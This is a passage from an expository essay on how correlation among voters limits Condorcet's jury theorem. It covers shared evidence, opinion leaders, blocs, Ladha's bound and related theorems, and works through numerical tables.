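In one distribution that Dietrich and Spiekermann draw, p(c) takes the values 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, with probabilities 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. Each value above 0.5 is more probable than the value equally far below it, so larger committees are right more often. But a single member is right with probability 0.57, and the majority's probability of being right approaches only 0.65 as the committee grows, a gain of eight percentage points.

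One counterexample has two equally common kinds of problem. Members are right with probability 0.99 on easy problems and 0.49 on difficult ones, so each member's overall competence is 0.74. But as the committee grows, its accuracy approaches 0.5, because a very large committee gets almost every difficult problem wrong. Three members do slightly better than one, at 0.742, but seven do slightly worse. Accuracy is about 0.71 with 101 members and about 0.51 with 10,001.

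The growth formula from Condorcet's proof explains the decline. Its last factor, [p(1 − p)]^(m+1) for a committee of 2m + 1, shrinks faster with m the further p is from one half. On easy problems a few members make the majority almost perfect, so further members add almost nothing. On difficult problems each new pair lowers the majority's accuracy slightly, and this continues for thousands of members. Whether adding members helps an already large committee therefore depends on the circumstances in which competence is closest to one half.

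Dietrich and Spiekermann regard this counterexample as somewhat artificial, because competence takes only two values and they are not symmetric around one half. But the asymmetry is plausible. It arises whenever a good source helps members a lot and a bad one misleads them only slightly, as when they have reliable knowledge of their own to weigh against the bad source.

The limit formula also applies when nobody can say what the shared source is. Dietrich describes a theorem by Krishna Ladha (1993) for an observer who has no information that distinguishes one voter from another. Such an observer should give a pattern of votes the same probability regardless of who casts which vote. A theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti then implies that votes in an unlimited population behave as if they were independent given some unknown common competence. The observer should trust a majority more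 than a single voter but, except in extreme cases, should not be certain that even a huge majority is right.

Under the limit formula, better education makes a very large electorate more accurate if it raises members' competence above one half on problems that used to mislead them. In Condorcet's original setting, a large electorate hardly needs education, since a competence of 0.51 already makes its majority almost certain to be right.

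### Jurors who see the same evidence

In a trial, the main shared source is the evidence presented in court. Jurors see the same witnesses and exhibits, and most legal systems forbid them to use anything else, including any independent information they have about the crime. Dietrich and List (2004) build on this fact in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*.

In Dietrich and List's model, guilt or innocence affects the votes only through the evidence. For every body of evidence there is an ideal verdict, which the best possible interpreter would reach without knowing what really happened. Each juror reaches that verdict with a probability above one half, so competence in this model means skill in reading the evidence. The ideal verdict may itself be false, as in their example of an innocent person who has no alibi and whose hair the wind has blown to the crime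 scene.

Let q₁ be the probability that the evidence points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and q₀ the probability that it points to innocence when the defendant is innocent. If every juror reads any body of evidence correctly with the same probability p, the majority convicts a guilty defendant with probability

q₁ · P(n, p) + (1 − q₁) · [1 − P(n, p)].

The first term covers the case where the evidence points to the right verdict and the majority reads it correctly. The second covers the case where the evidence is misleading and the majority misreads it, reaching the correct verdict by luck. As the jury grows, the first term approaches q₁ and the second approaches zero. For an innocent defendant, the limit is q₀. The committee in the first table is a case of this model, with q₁ = q₀ = 0.8 and p = 0.6.

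Dietrich and List also prove that the probability of reaching the ideal verdict approaches 1 as the jury grows, so a very large jury is almost certain to interpret the evidence as well as anyone could. Condorcet's conclusion would therefore hold if "correct" meant "justified by the available evidence", a reading Dietrich later suggested. An acquittal for lack of proof would then count as correct even if the defendant had committed the crime.

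The model changes what a verdict says about guilt. Without a shared source, a 61–40 vote to convict among jurors with p = 0.6 multiplies the odds of guilt by L, the factor of about 5,000 found earlier. With shared evidence, the same vote multiplies them by only

[q₁L + (1 − q₁)] / [(1 − q₀)L + q₀].

This ratio never exceeds q₁/(1 − q₀), however large L becomes. If q₁ and q₀ are both 0.9, the bound is 9, and the 61–40 vote comes within a fraction of a per cent of it. If guilt and innocence were equally likely before the trial, no vote can make guilt more than 90 per cent probable. A court that convicts only when the probability of guilt is above 95 per cent could therefore never convict, even if ten million jurors voted unanimously for guilt.

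The limits q₁ and q₀ depend on the assumption that jurors are better than chance at reading every possible body of evidence. This assumption is optimistic, since jurors can share a prejudice or a mistaken idea about what a liar looks like. The general formula covers such cases by treating the mistaken idea as part of the circumstances. If a jury misreads sound evidence more often than it misreads misleading evidence, its limit accuracy is lower than the quality of the evidence would allow.

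As a committee grows, the probability that its majority is right can approach 1 if each new member brings new evidence. The Stanford entry gives the example of chemists who each run their own experiment to find out whether a liquid contains a certain molecule. But the liquid's acidity might distort every test in the same way. Adding chemists would not remove this shared error, so the majority's accuracy would again approach only the probability that the error is harmless.

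### One opinion leader

A shared source can also be a person the members copy. Boland, Proschan and Tong (1989) introduced a model of this in *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems*. *To Lead or to be Led* (Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues, 2024) restates it with an opinion leader, such as a lobbyist or a television pundit, who announces a choice but usually has no vote. Each member adopts the leader's choice with probability π and otherwise follows a private judgment, which is right with probability p. In the original model, the leader is also right with probability p.

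Given the leader's choice, the members vote independently, so the limit formula applies with only two sets of circumstances. If the leader is right, a member is right with probability π + (1 − π)p, which is above one half whenever p is. If the leader is wrong, a member can be right only by not copying, with probability (1 − π)p. A very large committee overcomes the leader's error if

(1 − π)p > ½, or equivalently π < (2p − 1)/(2p).

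For p = 0.6, the threshold is 0.2/1.2, or one sixth. If members copy the leader less often than that, limit accuracy is 1. If they copy more often, the majority is wrong whenever the leader is, so limit accuracy equals the leader's competence. At exactly one sixth, the majority is right half the time when the leader is wrong. The table assumes the leader's competence is also 0.6.

| Probability of copying | 101 members | 10,001 members | Limit |
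|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.98 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.15 | about 0.83 | about 0.99 | 1 |
| 1/6 | about 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.8 |
| 0.20 | about 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

Every member in this table has competence 0.6, however often they copy the leader, because the leader's competence is also 0.6. A record of each member's past accuracy would therefore not reveal the leader's influence. When the rate of copying rises from 15 to 20 per cent, the accuracy of a committee of 101 falls by about nine percentage points, and that of a committee of 10,001 falls by almost forty. At 20 per cent, accuracy rises with size to about 0.75 at around forty members, then falls back to 0.6 as the committee grows further.

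The more competent the members are, the more often they can copy the leader before the leader decides the outcome. The threshold is 0.375 for p = 0.8 but only about 0.02 for p = 0.51, so a leader whom members copy one time in fifty can control a huge electorate of barely competent voters. The threshold never exceeds one half, so a leader whom members copy more than half the time decides for any large committee, however good the members' private judgment is.

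A leader who is more accurate than the members helps a small committee. Suppose the leader is right with probability 0.9, and each member copies the leader half the time and otherwise is right with probability 0.6. The majority of eleven members is then right with probability of about 0.90, compared with 0.75 if they ignored the leader. But this probability approaches 0.9 as the committee grows, and a committee of more than about forty would do better without the leader.

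Karge and colleagues extend the threshold to members of unequal competence, some of whom may be unreliable or malicious, and to votes among more than two alternatives. The threshold depends on Δp, the margin by which members' private judgments favour the correct alternative over its strongest rival, averaged over the committee. If π is below Δp/(1 + Δp), limit accuracy is 1 even if the leader is always wrong. With two alternatives and p = 0.6, Δp is 0.2, so the threshold is again one sixth.

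They also calculate how many members are enough to guarantee a given accuracy. With two alternatives, a committee is right at least 99 per cent of the time if it has at least 2 ln(100)/[Δp(1 − π) − π]² members. For Δp = 0.2, this is about 230 members if nobody copies, 1,440 if they copy 10 per cent of the time and 23,000 if they copy 15 per cent of the time. These are upper bounds, and fewer than 140 members are actually needed when nobody copies. Still, they show how steeply the number needed can rise as copying nears the threshold.

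### Can members defer and stay independent?

Estlund (1994), in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, argues that a common influence does not by itself make votes dependent. He is replying to John Rawls, who thought it clear that discussion makes people's votes dependent and that Condorcet's reasoning therefore doesn't apply to them. In the simplest case, each voter follows an infallible leader 70 per cent of the time. Each is then right with probability 0.7, and one voter being right need not make another more likely to be right. In terms of the limit formula, a leader who never errs does not vary, and so cannot make votes vary together.

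Estlund's main example has a leader who is right 80 per cent of the time and two voters, A and B, who each agree with the leader 60 per cent of the time. The combinations have the following probabilities.

| | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader right | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Leader wrong | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

Each voter is right with probability 0.26 + 0.24 + 0.10 = 0.6. Both are right with probability 0.26 + 0.10 = 0.36, which equals 0.6 × 0.6, so whether A is right is independent of whether B is right. Estlund compares this with an earlier situation in which the same voters had competence 0.55 and paid no special attention to the leader. Deferring to the leader raised their competence to 0.6 and left them independent.

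The example proves that the two are compatible, but it depends on an unusual balance. When the leader is wrong, A and B always vote alike. When the leader is right, they are right together less often than independent voters would be, which exactly offsets the first effect. In the opinion-leader model, members decide separately whether to copy, so nothing offsets the leader's influence. Two members' votes are then positively correlated unless the leader is infallible, always wrong or ignored.

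The balance also becomes impossible in a large committee. The share of correct votes among n independent voters with competence 0.6 has variance 0.24/n. But if each voter follows the leader to the same extent as A and B, the expected share is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 when the leader is right and 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 when the leader is wrong. This difference alone contributes 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.125² = 0.0025 to the variance. So 0.24/n must be at least 0.0025, which means that at most 96 such voters can all be independent of one another.

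Suppose a much larger electorate defers in this way and its votes are independent given the leader's choice. As the electorate grows, the probability that its majority is right approaches 0.8 plus half of 0.2, or 0.9. Before they deferred, the same voters each had a competence of 0.55, and their majority's accuracy approached 1. Deference therefore makes a very large electorate less accurate, even though it makes each voter more competent. Estlund is right that the presence of leaders doesn't settle whether votes are independent, but for very large committees the exceptions are narrow, and the clearest is an infallible leader.

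### Shared and private cues

Biologists have studied the same problem in animals that decide as a group. Kao and Couzin (2014) note in *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes* that earlier work on the wisdom of crowds assumed each individual makes an independent estimate from a single cue. Real surroundings offer several cues, many of them correlated across space and time, so neighbours perceive much the same thing. In their theoretical model, described in PsyPost's *smaller groups exhibit more accurate decision making*, a group chooses between two possible food sources.

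Suppose all members see a shared cue that is right 60 per cent of the time, and each also has a private cue that is right 90 per cent of the time. Each member follows the shared cue half the time and the private cue otherwise. A member is then right with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 when the shared cue is right, and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 when it is wrong.

| Members | Shared cue right | Shared cue wrong | Overall |
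|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.450 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.993 | 0.425 | 0.766 |
| 11 | nearly 1 | 0.367 | 0.747 |
| 101 | nearly 1 | about 0.16 | about 0.66 |
| Limit | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |

Three is the best size. A committee of eleven is less accurate than a single member, and a very large one is only as accurate as the shared cue, even though every member has a far better private cue. The algebra is the same as for the opinion leader, with the shared cue in the leader's place. With private cues this good, the threshold for how often members follow the shared cue is 4/9, so members who follow it half the time are only slightly above the threshold. If they followed it 40 per cent of the time, accuracy would approach 1 as the committee grew.

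According to the Max Planck Institute of Animal Behavior's *Collective Decision-Making*, accuracy kept improving with group size in only a minority of the environments that Kao and Couzin examined. In most of them, accuracy peaked at a finite size, often a small one. These environments are settings of a model, so the finding doesn't establish how often animals or people face conditions that favor a small group, but it does show that such conditions can arise without unusual assumptions.

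The relevant size is the number of members who influence the decision. Couzin makes this point in Princeton University's *Too many chefs* (2014), which cites studies of fish schools in which a few individuals lead the rest. Kao suggests that such hierarchies could let animals decide as accurately as a small group while keeping a large group's protection from predators.

If every member follows the more reliable cue, the committee avoids the problem when that cue is private, as in the table, but not when it is shared. Suppose the shared source is right 80 per cent of the time and private judgment 60 per cent. Anyone deciding alone should follow the shared source, but a committee whose members all do so is right 80 per cent of the time, whatever its size. If they all relied on private judgment instead, each would be right less often, but the majority would be right more than 80 per cent of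 the time with seventeen or more members, and about 98 per cent of the time with 101.

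## Can competence and average correlation predict a large committee's accuracy?

To use the limit formula, an observer must know how often the circumstances leave members more likely to be wrong than right, and outsiders seldom know this. It is easier to estimate competence, p, and average correlation, r, from a record of past decisions. Average correlation is the correlation between two members' being right, averaged over all pairs of members. Together, p and r determine how much the share of correct votes varies from one decision to the next, and they set a minimum for majority accuracy. But of two very large committees with the same p and r, one can have a majority that is right about half the time and the other a majority that is almost always right.

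### How many votes a committee is worth

Suppose every member has competence p. The variance of the number of correct votes is the sum of the n individual variances, each p(1 − p), plus the covariances of all n(n − 1) ordered pairs, which average r · p(1 − p). Dividing by n² gives the variance of the share of correct votes:

V = p(1 − p) · [1 + (n − 1)r] / n.

V depends only on the total of the covariances, so many slightly correlated pairs can give the same V as a few strongly correlated ones. As the committee grows, V shrinks to zero if r is zero, but it never falls below r · p(1 − p) if r stays at some positive value.

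The share of correct votes among m independent members has variance p(1 − p)/m. Setting this equal to V and solving for m gives the effective number of votes, the number of independent votes whose share of correct votes would vary as much as the real committee's does:

effective number of votes = n / [1 + (n − 1)r].

This never exceeds 1/r when r is positive. The table uses r = 0.1 and also gives the standard deviation of the share of correct votes when p = 0.6.

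| Members | Effective number of votes | Standard deviation of the share | Same, for independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 0.214 | 0.155 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 0.162 | 0.049 |
| 10,000 | 9.99 | 0.155 | 0.005 |
| Limit | 10 | 0.155 | 0 |

Most of the benefit of size comes early. At r = 0.1, nine members are worth five independent votes and 81 are worth nine, and all further members together add less than one more. A lower correlation raises the limit to 100 independent votes at r = 0.01 and 1,000 at r = 0.001, but a national electorate would still be far larger than either.

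The same idea applies when sources estimate an unknown quantity instead of voting. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that a set of sources with correlated errors is worth a smaller number of independent ones.

The effective number of votes describes variance, though, and a majority decision depends only on which side of one half the share falls.

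### A guaranteed minimum

Krishna Ladha proved in 1992 that competence and correlation guarantee a certain majority accuracy, whatever else is true of the votes. In the form that Arrhenius and Markström give, the theorem also covers members of unequal competence. If average competence p̄ exceeds one half by δ, and V is again the variance of the share of correct votes, then

majority accuracy ≥ δ² / (V + δ²).

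The proof is a one-sided version of the Chebyshev argument. Let D be the amount by which the share of correct votes falls short of p̄, so that D has mean zero and variance V. If the majority is wrong, D is at least δ. For any t ≥ 0, (D + t)² is then at least (δ + t)². Since (D + t)² has expected value V + t², the probability of a wrong majority cannot exceed

(V + t²) / (δ + t)².

This holds for every t, and the expression is smallest at t = V/δ, where it equals V/(V + δ²). Subtracting that from 1 gives Ladha's bound.

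For 101 independent members with p = 0.6, the bound is 0.81, which is better than the 0.76 from Chebyshev's inequality but well below the true probability of 0.98. With r = 0.1, the bound drops to 0.28, and as the committee grows it approaches 0.01/(0.024 + 0.01), or about 0.294. So for these values of p and r, the bound guarantees only that a very large committee is right at least 29 per cent of the time.

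The bound guarantees that a very large committee does at least as well as a single member when r ≤ [(p − ½)/p]². This condition comes from setting V to its limit, r · p(1 − p), and requiring the bound to be at least p. The largest r allowed is 1/36, or about 0.028, for p = 0.6. It is about 0.14 for p = 0.8 and only about 0.0004 for p = 0.51.

The opinion-leader model reaches these limits. When members copy a leader of the same competence with probability π, the correlation between any two of them is π², because their votes are linked only when both copy. The threshold of 1/6 for p = 0.6 therefore corresponds to a correlation of 1/36. Just above that threshold, limit accuracy is 0.6, the lowest that Ladha's bound allows for any committee with this competence and correlation.

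### When the correlation thins out

If V goes to zero while δ doesn't, Ladha's bound goes to 1. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, builds a general theorem on this fact. It concerns a whole family of possible electorates of every size, since nobody knows the exact pattern of dependence in a real one. For a majority vote between two alternatives, its conditions amount to the following:

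- Whichever alternative is correct, every voter's competence exceeds one half by at least the same fixed margin.
- The average variance of a single vote, divided by the number of voters, goes to zero. This is automatic here, since the variance of a yes-or-no vote cannot exceed ¼.
- The average covariance between two different voters goes to zero as the electorate grows, even in the least favourable electorate of each size that the model allows.

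The probability of a correct decision then approaches 1. Pivato notes that for two alternatives this is very close to what Ladha had proved. The theorem also covers plurality votes among many alternatives, rankings, and averages of numerical estimates, where the second condition does exclude some cases.

Pivato considers social networks in which only neighbours are correlated, and shows that average covariance vanishes as the electorate grows if the average number of neighbours grows more slowly than the electorate. Suppose each voter has a correlation of 0.5 with 100 acquaintances and none with anybody else. Average correlation is then 0.005 among 10,000 voters and 0.00005 among a million. The effective number of votes is about n/51, so a million voters are equivalent to nearly 20,000 independent ones. If each voter instead had a correlation of 0.5 with one per cent of the electorate, average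 correlation would stay at 0.005 and no electorate would be equivalent to more than 200 independent voters.

Some people in such a network may have enormous numbers of neighbours. In many social networks, the share of people with k neighbours falls roughly as 1/k^α, with α typically between 2 and 3, and the average number of neighbours stays finite for any α above 2. Pivato also allows correlation between people who are not neighbours, provided it fades fast enough with their distance in the network to offset the growing number of people at each distance.

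The theorem offers reassurance about gossip among friends but little about a shared source that reaches everyone. A misleading witness report or a false premise in the textbooks affects a fixed share of voter pairs however large the population grows, so the average covariance need not approach zero.

### Equal correlation, unequal limits

If r stays positive as the committee grows, the majority's accuracy depends on more than p and r. For example, three committees could each have p = 0.6 and r = 0.1. In each committee, all members have the same chance of being right on a given decision. This shared chance takes one of two values, which can change between decisions, and members vote independently given that value. The correlation between any two members is then the variance of the shared chance divided by p(1 − p), so a variance of 0.024 gives r = 0.1.

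In committee A, the members' common chance of being right is 0.445 or 0.755, with equal probability. In committee B, it is 0.51 about 75 per cent of the time and 0.867 otherwise. In committee C, it is 0.499 about 70 per cent of the time and 0.838 otherwise. This chance has the same mean and variance in all three committees.

| Members | Committee A | Committee B | Committee C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
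| 3 | 0.634 | 0.625 | 0.627 |
| 101 | about 0.57 | about 0.69 | about 0.64 |
| 10,001 | 0.50 | about 0.98 | about 0.59 |
| Limit | 0.5 | 1 | 0.298 |

By the limit formula, a committee's accuracy approaches the probability that the common chance exceeds one half as the committee grows. That probability is 0.5 for A, 1 for B and 0.298 for C. Moving C's lower value closer to one half, and adjusting the upper one to keep the variance the same, brings the limit arbitrarily close to Ladha's bound of 0.294. The bound therefore cannot be improved using p and r alone, and the limiting accuracy for p = 0.6 and r = 0.1 can lie anywhere from just above 0.294 to 1.

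The lower values of committees B and C differ by barely one percentage point, yet as they grow, B approaches certainty of being right while C ends up wrong 70 per cent of the time. The difference appears only in very large committees, since even with 10,001 members C is still right more often than not.

An organiser could hardly tell A from B using the record of small committees. With three members, the frequency of correct majorities differs by less than a percentage point, so it would take more than ten thousand decisions to tell them apart that way. A large committee's record is much more informative, if someone later learns the correct answers. The share of correct votes would cluster around 44.5 and 75.5 per cent in A and around 51 and 86.7 per cent in B, and a few dozen decisions would be enough to show the difference.

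In less contrived cases the effective number of votes is a fair guide. Suppose an urn holds 54 white balls for a correct vote and 36 black ones for an incorrect vote. Each member draws a ball, votes accordingly and returns it with ten more of the same colour, so early votes influence later ones. Here too p = 0.6 and r = 0.1, but the common chance of a correct vote that emerges varies smoothly between 0 and 1. As the committee grows, the majority's accuracy approaches about 0.73, practically the same as that of ten independent members. Pivato mentions such urns as a simple model of contagious opinion. Earlier work by Berg and by Ladha had shown that in this model the group beats an individual but does not approach certainty. Using the effective number of votes to predict accuracy in effect assumes a smooth spread of this kind.

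### The best and worst cases

How far can accuracy range if nothing is known about the correlations at all? Kaniovski (2013), in *Theorems for Exchangeable Binary Random Variables with Applications to Voting Theory*, gives the exact limits. If n members have competence p and a decision needs k correct votes, the probability P of a correct decision satisfies

max{(np − k + 1)/(n − k + 1), 0} ≤ P ≤ min{np/k, 1}.

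Both limits follow from the expected number of correct votes, np. A correct decision has at least k correct votes, so np is at least kP, which gives the upper limit. A correct decision has at most n correct votes and an incorrect one has at most k − 1, so np is at most nP + (k − 1)(1 − P), which gives the lower limit.

For a given p, a committee's majority is right least often when either all the members are right or just under half of them are. With p = 0.6, the majority can be right as little as 40 per cent of the time in a committee of three. In a very large committee the figure can fall to 20 per cent, if everyone is right in a fifth of decisions and slightly less than half are right in the rest. The majority is right most often when its correct majorities are no larger than necessary. Even with p = 0.4, a very large committee can be right 80 per cent of the time, if a bare majority is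 right in four decisions out of five and everyone is wrong in the fifth.

Knowing r narrows the range. If members are interchangeable, we can describe the committee completely with n + 1 unknown probabilities, one for each possible number of correct votes. These probabilities must be non-negative, add up to 1, and match the mean and variance of the number of correct votes, which p and r fix. Majority accuracy is a sum of some of these probabilities, so we can find its highest and lowest possible values with linear programming, which maximises or minimises a sum under constraints like these.

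One of Kaniovski's examples is a committee of three with p = 0.75 and r = 0.2. Its majority accuracy is 0.788, compared with 0.844 for independent votes. But other committees of three with the same p and r have accuracies anywhere from 0.70 to 0.90. In the most accurate one, all three members are right 45 per cent of the time, exactly two are right another 45 per cent, and none is right the remaining 10 per cent. This committee is more accurate than three independent members, even though every pair of its members is positively correlated.

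Kaniovski's figure of 0.788 assumes that three or more votes depend on one another only through the correlations between pairs. *Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments* (Kaniovski and Zaigraev, 2026) makes the same assumption. Under this assumption, positive correlation always makes a jury of competent members less accurate, and can make it less accurate than a single juror. A three-member jury is less accurate than one juror whenever the correlation r exceeds one third, at any competence between one half and 1.

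The assumption is unsuitable for large committees because it forces r below about 2/(n − 1). With p = 0.6 and r = 0.1, a committee that satisfies it can have at most 21 members. The restriction arises because the assumption leaves out the dependence among three or more votes. Kaniovski and Zaigraev attribute it instead to the members being interchangeable, but committees A, B and C also have interchangeable members and keep r = 0.1 at any size.

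Under a different assumption about that dependence, correlation has no effect on majority accuracy. *Theorems for Exchangeable Binary Random Variables with Applications* (Kaniovski, 2010) keeps the probabilities of the voting patterns as close as possible to those of independent votes, measured by squared differences, while matching the required competences and correlations. The majority of three members with p = 0.6 is then right with probability 0.648 whether r is 0 or 0.1. This mathematical construction doesn't explain where the votes come from, but it proves that r by itself doesn't have to reduce a committee's accuracy.

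### When certainty is possible

Peleg and Zamir (2010), in *Extending the Condorcet Jury Theorem to a general dependent jury*, prove that under any pattern of dependence, majority accuracy approaches 1 if average competence p̄ stays above one half and V/(p̄ − ½)² goes to zero. This covers committees whose margin above one half shrinks as they grow, as long as the variance V shrinks faster than the square of the margin.

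The condition is hard to meet when competence is low. Among a million voters with r = 0.001, V is about 0.00025. If p = 0.6, the ratio is small and Ladha's bound guarantees an accuracy of at least 0.977. If p = 0.51, it guarantees only 0.29, although the majority of a million independent voters with the same competence would almost never be wrong.

Peleg and Zamir also give a condition without which certainty is out of reach. If limit accuracy is 1, the share S of correct votes in a very large committee almost always lies between ½ and 1. Then (S − ½)(1 − S) is not negative, and taking its expected value and rearranging gives

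V ≤ (p − ½)(1 − p).

For members of equal competence, this means that the committee can approach certainty only if r, in the limit, does not exceed (p − ½)/p. This threshold is one sixth for p = 0.6 and 0.375 for p = 0.8. It never exceeds 0.5, so a large committee with an average correlation above 0.5 cannot approach certainty at any competence below 1.

Meeting this condition does not guarantee an accurate majority. Suppose a committee of 101 has 51 members who are always right and 50 who vote alike and are right a fifth of the time. Average competence is 0.604, and the majority is always right. If one of the 51 joins the group that votes alike, average competence falls only to 0.596, but the majority is right just a fifth of the time. If a lottery reassigns the roles before each decision, all members have the same competence and every pair has the same correlation, which is about 0.16 in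 both committees.

The committee with 51 infallible members is an example of what Peleg and Zamir (2008), in *Condorcet Jury Theorem*, call interlacing. They mix members who are always right into an arbitrary sequence of other members, so that the infallible ones form a majority at every committee size. The majority's accuracy then has a limit of 1, even if average covariance stays positive however large the committee grows.

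A committee's accuracy need not settle down as it grows. In another of their constructions, independent members and members who all copy one person join in alternating blocks, each long enough to change the balance. Suppose everyone has competence 0.6. The majority is almost certainly right when the independent members greatly outnumber the copiers, but right only about 60 per cent of the time when the copiers regain a bare majority. Accuracy keeps alternating between these levels however large the committee becomes. An observer who checked only the favourable sizes would see the variance of the share of correct votes going to zero and wrongly conclude that accuracy was approaching 100 per cent.

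Peleg and Zamir are more broadly interested in jurors who vote strategically, perhaps against their own evidence, to make the verdict correct. They rely on a 1998 theorem by McLennan. If all jurors have that aim, the combination of voting strategies that makes the verdict most accurate is an equilibrium, meaning that no juror could make the verdict more accurate by changing only their own strategy. So if some way of using the evidence gives limit accuracy 1, some equilibria do too. Suppose a minority of jurors have independent evidence that is usually right, while the rest have evidence that is always wrong. If every juror follows their evidence, the majority is wrong, but if the misled jurors tossed coins instead, the informed minority would decide the verdict of a very large jury. The theorem doesn't show how the jurors would find out which of them should toss coins.

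### Negative correlation

If r is negative, the share of correct votes varies less than it would with independent votes, and the effective number of votes exceeds n. In a large committee, however, r can be only slightly negative. Since V cannot be negative, r cannot be below −1/(n − 1), which is −0.5 for three members but only −0.01 for 101.

Even a correlation this small can have a large effect, because it applies to every pair. At the minimum correlation, V is zero and the number of correct votes is the same every time. This happens in Arrhenius and Markström's example, where a bare majority is always right. With 101 members, exactly 51 randomly selected members are right each time, so each member's competence is 51/101, or about 0.505. Independent members of that competence would have a correct majority only about 54 per cent of the time. If the committee grew while competence stayed at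 (n + 1)/(2n), the accuracy of a majority of independent members would fall towards one half.

Ladha's bound is exactly 1 for this committee because the variance V is zero. Arrhenius and Markström mistakenly remark that the bound goes to zero as the committee grows. That would happen only if one counted the variances of the individual votes and left out the negative covariances that cancel them.

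Negative correlation helps only by keeping the share of correct votes close to its average, so it helps only when that average is above one half. If exactly 50 of 101 members were right every time, the correlation would be just as negative and the majority would always be wrong. When average competence is above one half and the covariances add up to zero or less, Peleg and Zamir's sufficient condition implies that the probability that the committee's majority is right approaches one whenever (p̄ − ½)√n grows without bound, which is the same requirement as for independent votes.

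A large committee cannot have much negative correlation on average, but in practice negative correlation between some members can offset positive correlation between others. Suppose half the members read one newspaper and half read another, and on each question exactly one of the two is misleading. Members are right with probability 0.4 when their paper is misleading and 0.8 when it isn't. The share of correct votes then stays near 0.6, so limit accuracy is 1. If everyone read the same paper, and it was misleading half the time, limit accuracy would be one half.

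Pivato recommends cultivating negative correlation through voters who think differently, a free press that exposes them to opposing opinions, and the adversarial procedure of common-law trials. Opposing parties can also produce it, but Pivato warns that the harm from correlation within each party may outweigh the benefit of opposition between them.

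## What happens when the members fall into blocs?

A bloc is a subgroup whose members depend on the same source, such as a party line or a newspaper, and so tend to be right or wrong together. A simple model separates the effect of blocs on majority accuracy from that of ability by fixing every member's competence at 0.6.

The committee consists of k blocs of equal size. Each bloc has its own source, which is right with probability 0.6, and the sources are independent of one another. Each member adopts the answer of their bloc's source with probability π and otherwise judges privately, also with a 0.6 chance of being right. With one bloc, this is the opinion-leader model, in which limit accuracy drops from 1 to 0.6 once π exceeds one sixth.

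### Five sources, any number of members

By the formulas that Karge gives in *Bridging Dependence* (2026), a member with competence 0.6 is right with probability 0.6 + 0.4π when the source is right and 0.6 − 0.6π when it is wrong. As the blocs grow, the share of correct votes in each one settles at one of these two values. If j of the k sources are right, the share in the whole committee therefore approaches

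0.6 − 0.6π + π · j/k.

This is a majority when

j/k > 0.6 − 0.1/π.

Limit accuracy is the probability that enough sources are right to satisfy this condition, plus half the probability of an exact tie.

If members always follow their source, π is 1 and the majority is right only when more than half the sources are right. With five blocs, this happens with probability 0.683, which is the accuracy of five independent people. The size of the blocs has no effect here, so five blocs of a million members each are as accurate as five blocs of one.

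If members follow their source only 40 per cent of the time, 76 per cent of a bloc votes correctly when its source is right and 36 per cent when it is wrong. Two right sources out of five are enough for a correct majority, because the share of correct votes is 0.4 × 0.76 + 0.6 × 0.36 = 0.52. The majority is wrong only if fewer than two sources are right, so limit accuracy is 1 − 0.4⁵ − 5 × 0.6 × 0.4⁴, or 0.913. Private judgment can tip the vote when the sources are nearly evenly divided, but it cannot make up for five wrong sources.

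| Probability of following | Right sources needed, out of five | Limit accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/6 | 0 | 1 |
| Between 1/6 and 1/4 | 1 | 0.990 |
| Between 1/4 and 1/2 | 2 | 0.913 |
| Above 1/2 | 3 | 0.683 |

As the committee grows without limit, members who follow their source 51 per cent of the time reduce the majority's accuracy as much as members who always follow it, while members who follow it 49 per cent of the time reduce it far less. Arrhenius and Markström point out that the probability of a correct decision changes continuously with the strength of the correlations. This is true for a committee of any given size, but the change becomes steeper as the committee grows. Raising the probability of following from 0.49 to 0.51 lowers the majority's accuracy by about one percentage point in a committee of 105, and from about 0.84 to about 0.76 in a committee of 10,005. In the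 limit, it lowers accuracy by 23 points.

The effective number of votes does not reflect this step, because it is about 20 on both sides of one half. That value suggests an accuracy of roughly 0.82, which is too low on one side and too high on the other.

More blocs generally help, though not at every step.

| Blocs | Limit if members always follow | Limit if they follow 40 per cent of the time |
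|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.840 |
| 3 | 0.648 | 0.648 |
| 5 | 0.683 | 0.913 |
| 7 | 0.710 | 0.904 |
| 25 | 0.846 | 0.996 |
| 101 | about 0.98 | nearly 1 |

The middle column repeats Condorcet's figures for independent members, with blocs in place of people. The last column drops from 0.840 to 0.648 when a third bloc is added, because a correct majority then needs two right sources instead of one. A single right source makes 56 per cent of the votes correct when there are two blocs, but just over 49 per cent when there are three. Such drops get smaller as the number of blocs increases.

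### A bloc with a sixth of the seats

Blocs are seldom equal in size. If one bloc holds 51 per cent of the seats and always follows its source, the committee's decision is always that source's answer. However large the committee grows, its accuracy stays at the source's 0.6, even if the other 49 per cent vote independently of the bloc and of each other.

A much smaller bloc can have the same effect. Suppose a bloc with a share s of the seats always follows its source, while everyone else votes independently with competence 0.6. When the source is wrong, only outsiders vote correctly, and their correct votes approach a share 0.6(1 − s) of the total as the committee grows. This share is below one half when s exceeds one sixth, because the bloc then outweighs the outsiders' 60 to 40 lead. A bloc with 17 per cent of the seats therefore holds limit accuracy at 0.6, the accuracy of its source.

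The threshold of one sixth is the same as in the opinion-leader model. A very large committee loses as much accuracy when a sixth of its members always follow a source as when all of them follow it a sixth of the time. If the bloc's members follow the source only with probability π, the bloc's share of the committee multiplied by π must stay below one sixth.

The full effect of a bloc just above the threshold appears only in a large committee. If 20 of 101 members form a solid bloc, the majority is right about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent if 2,000 of 10,001 members do. Both committees would be right much more often without the bloc.

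### When accuracy approaches certainty

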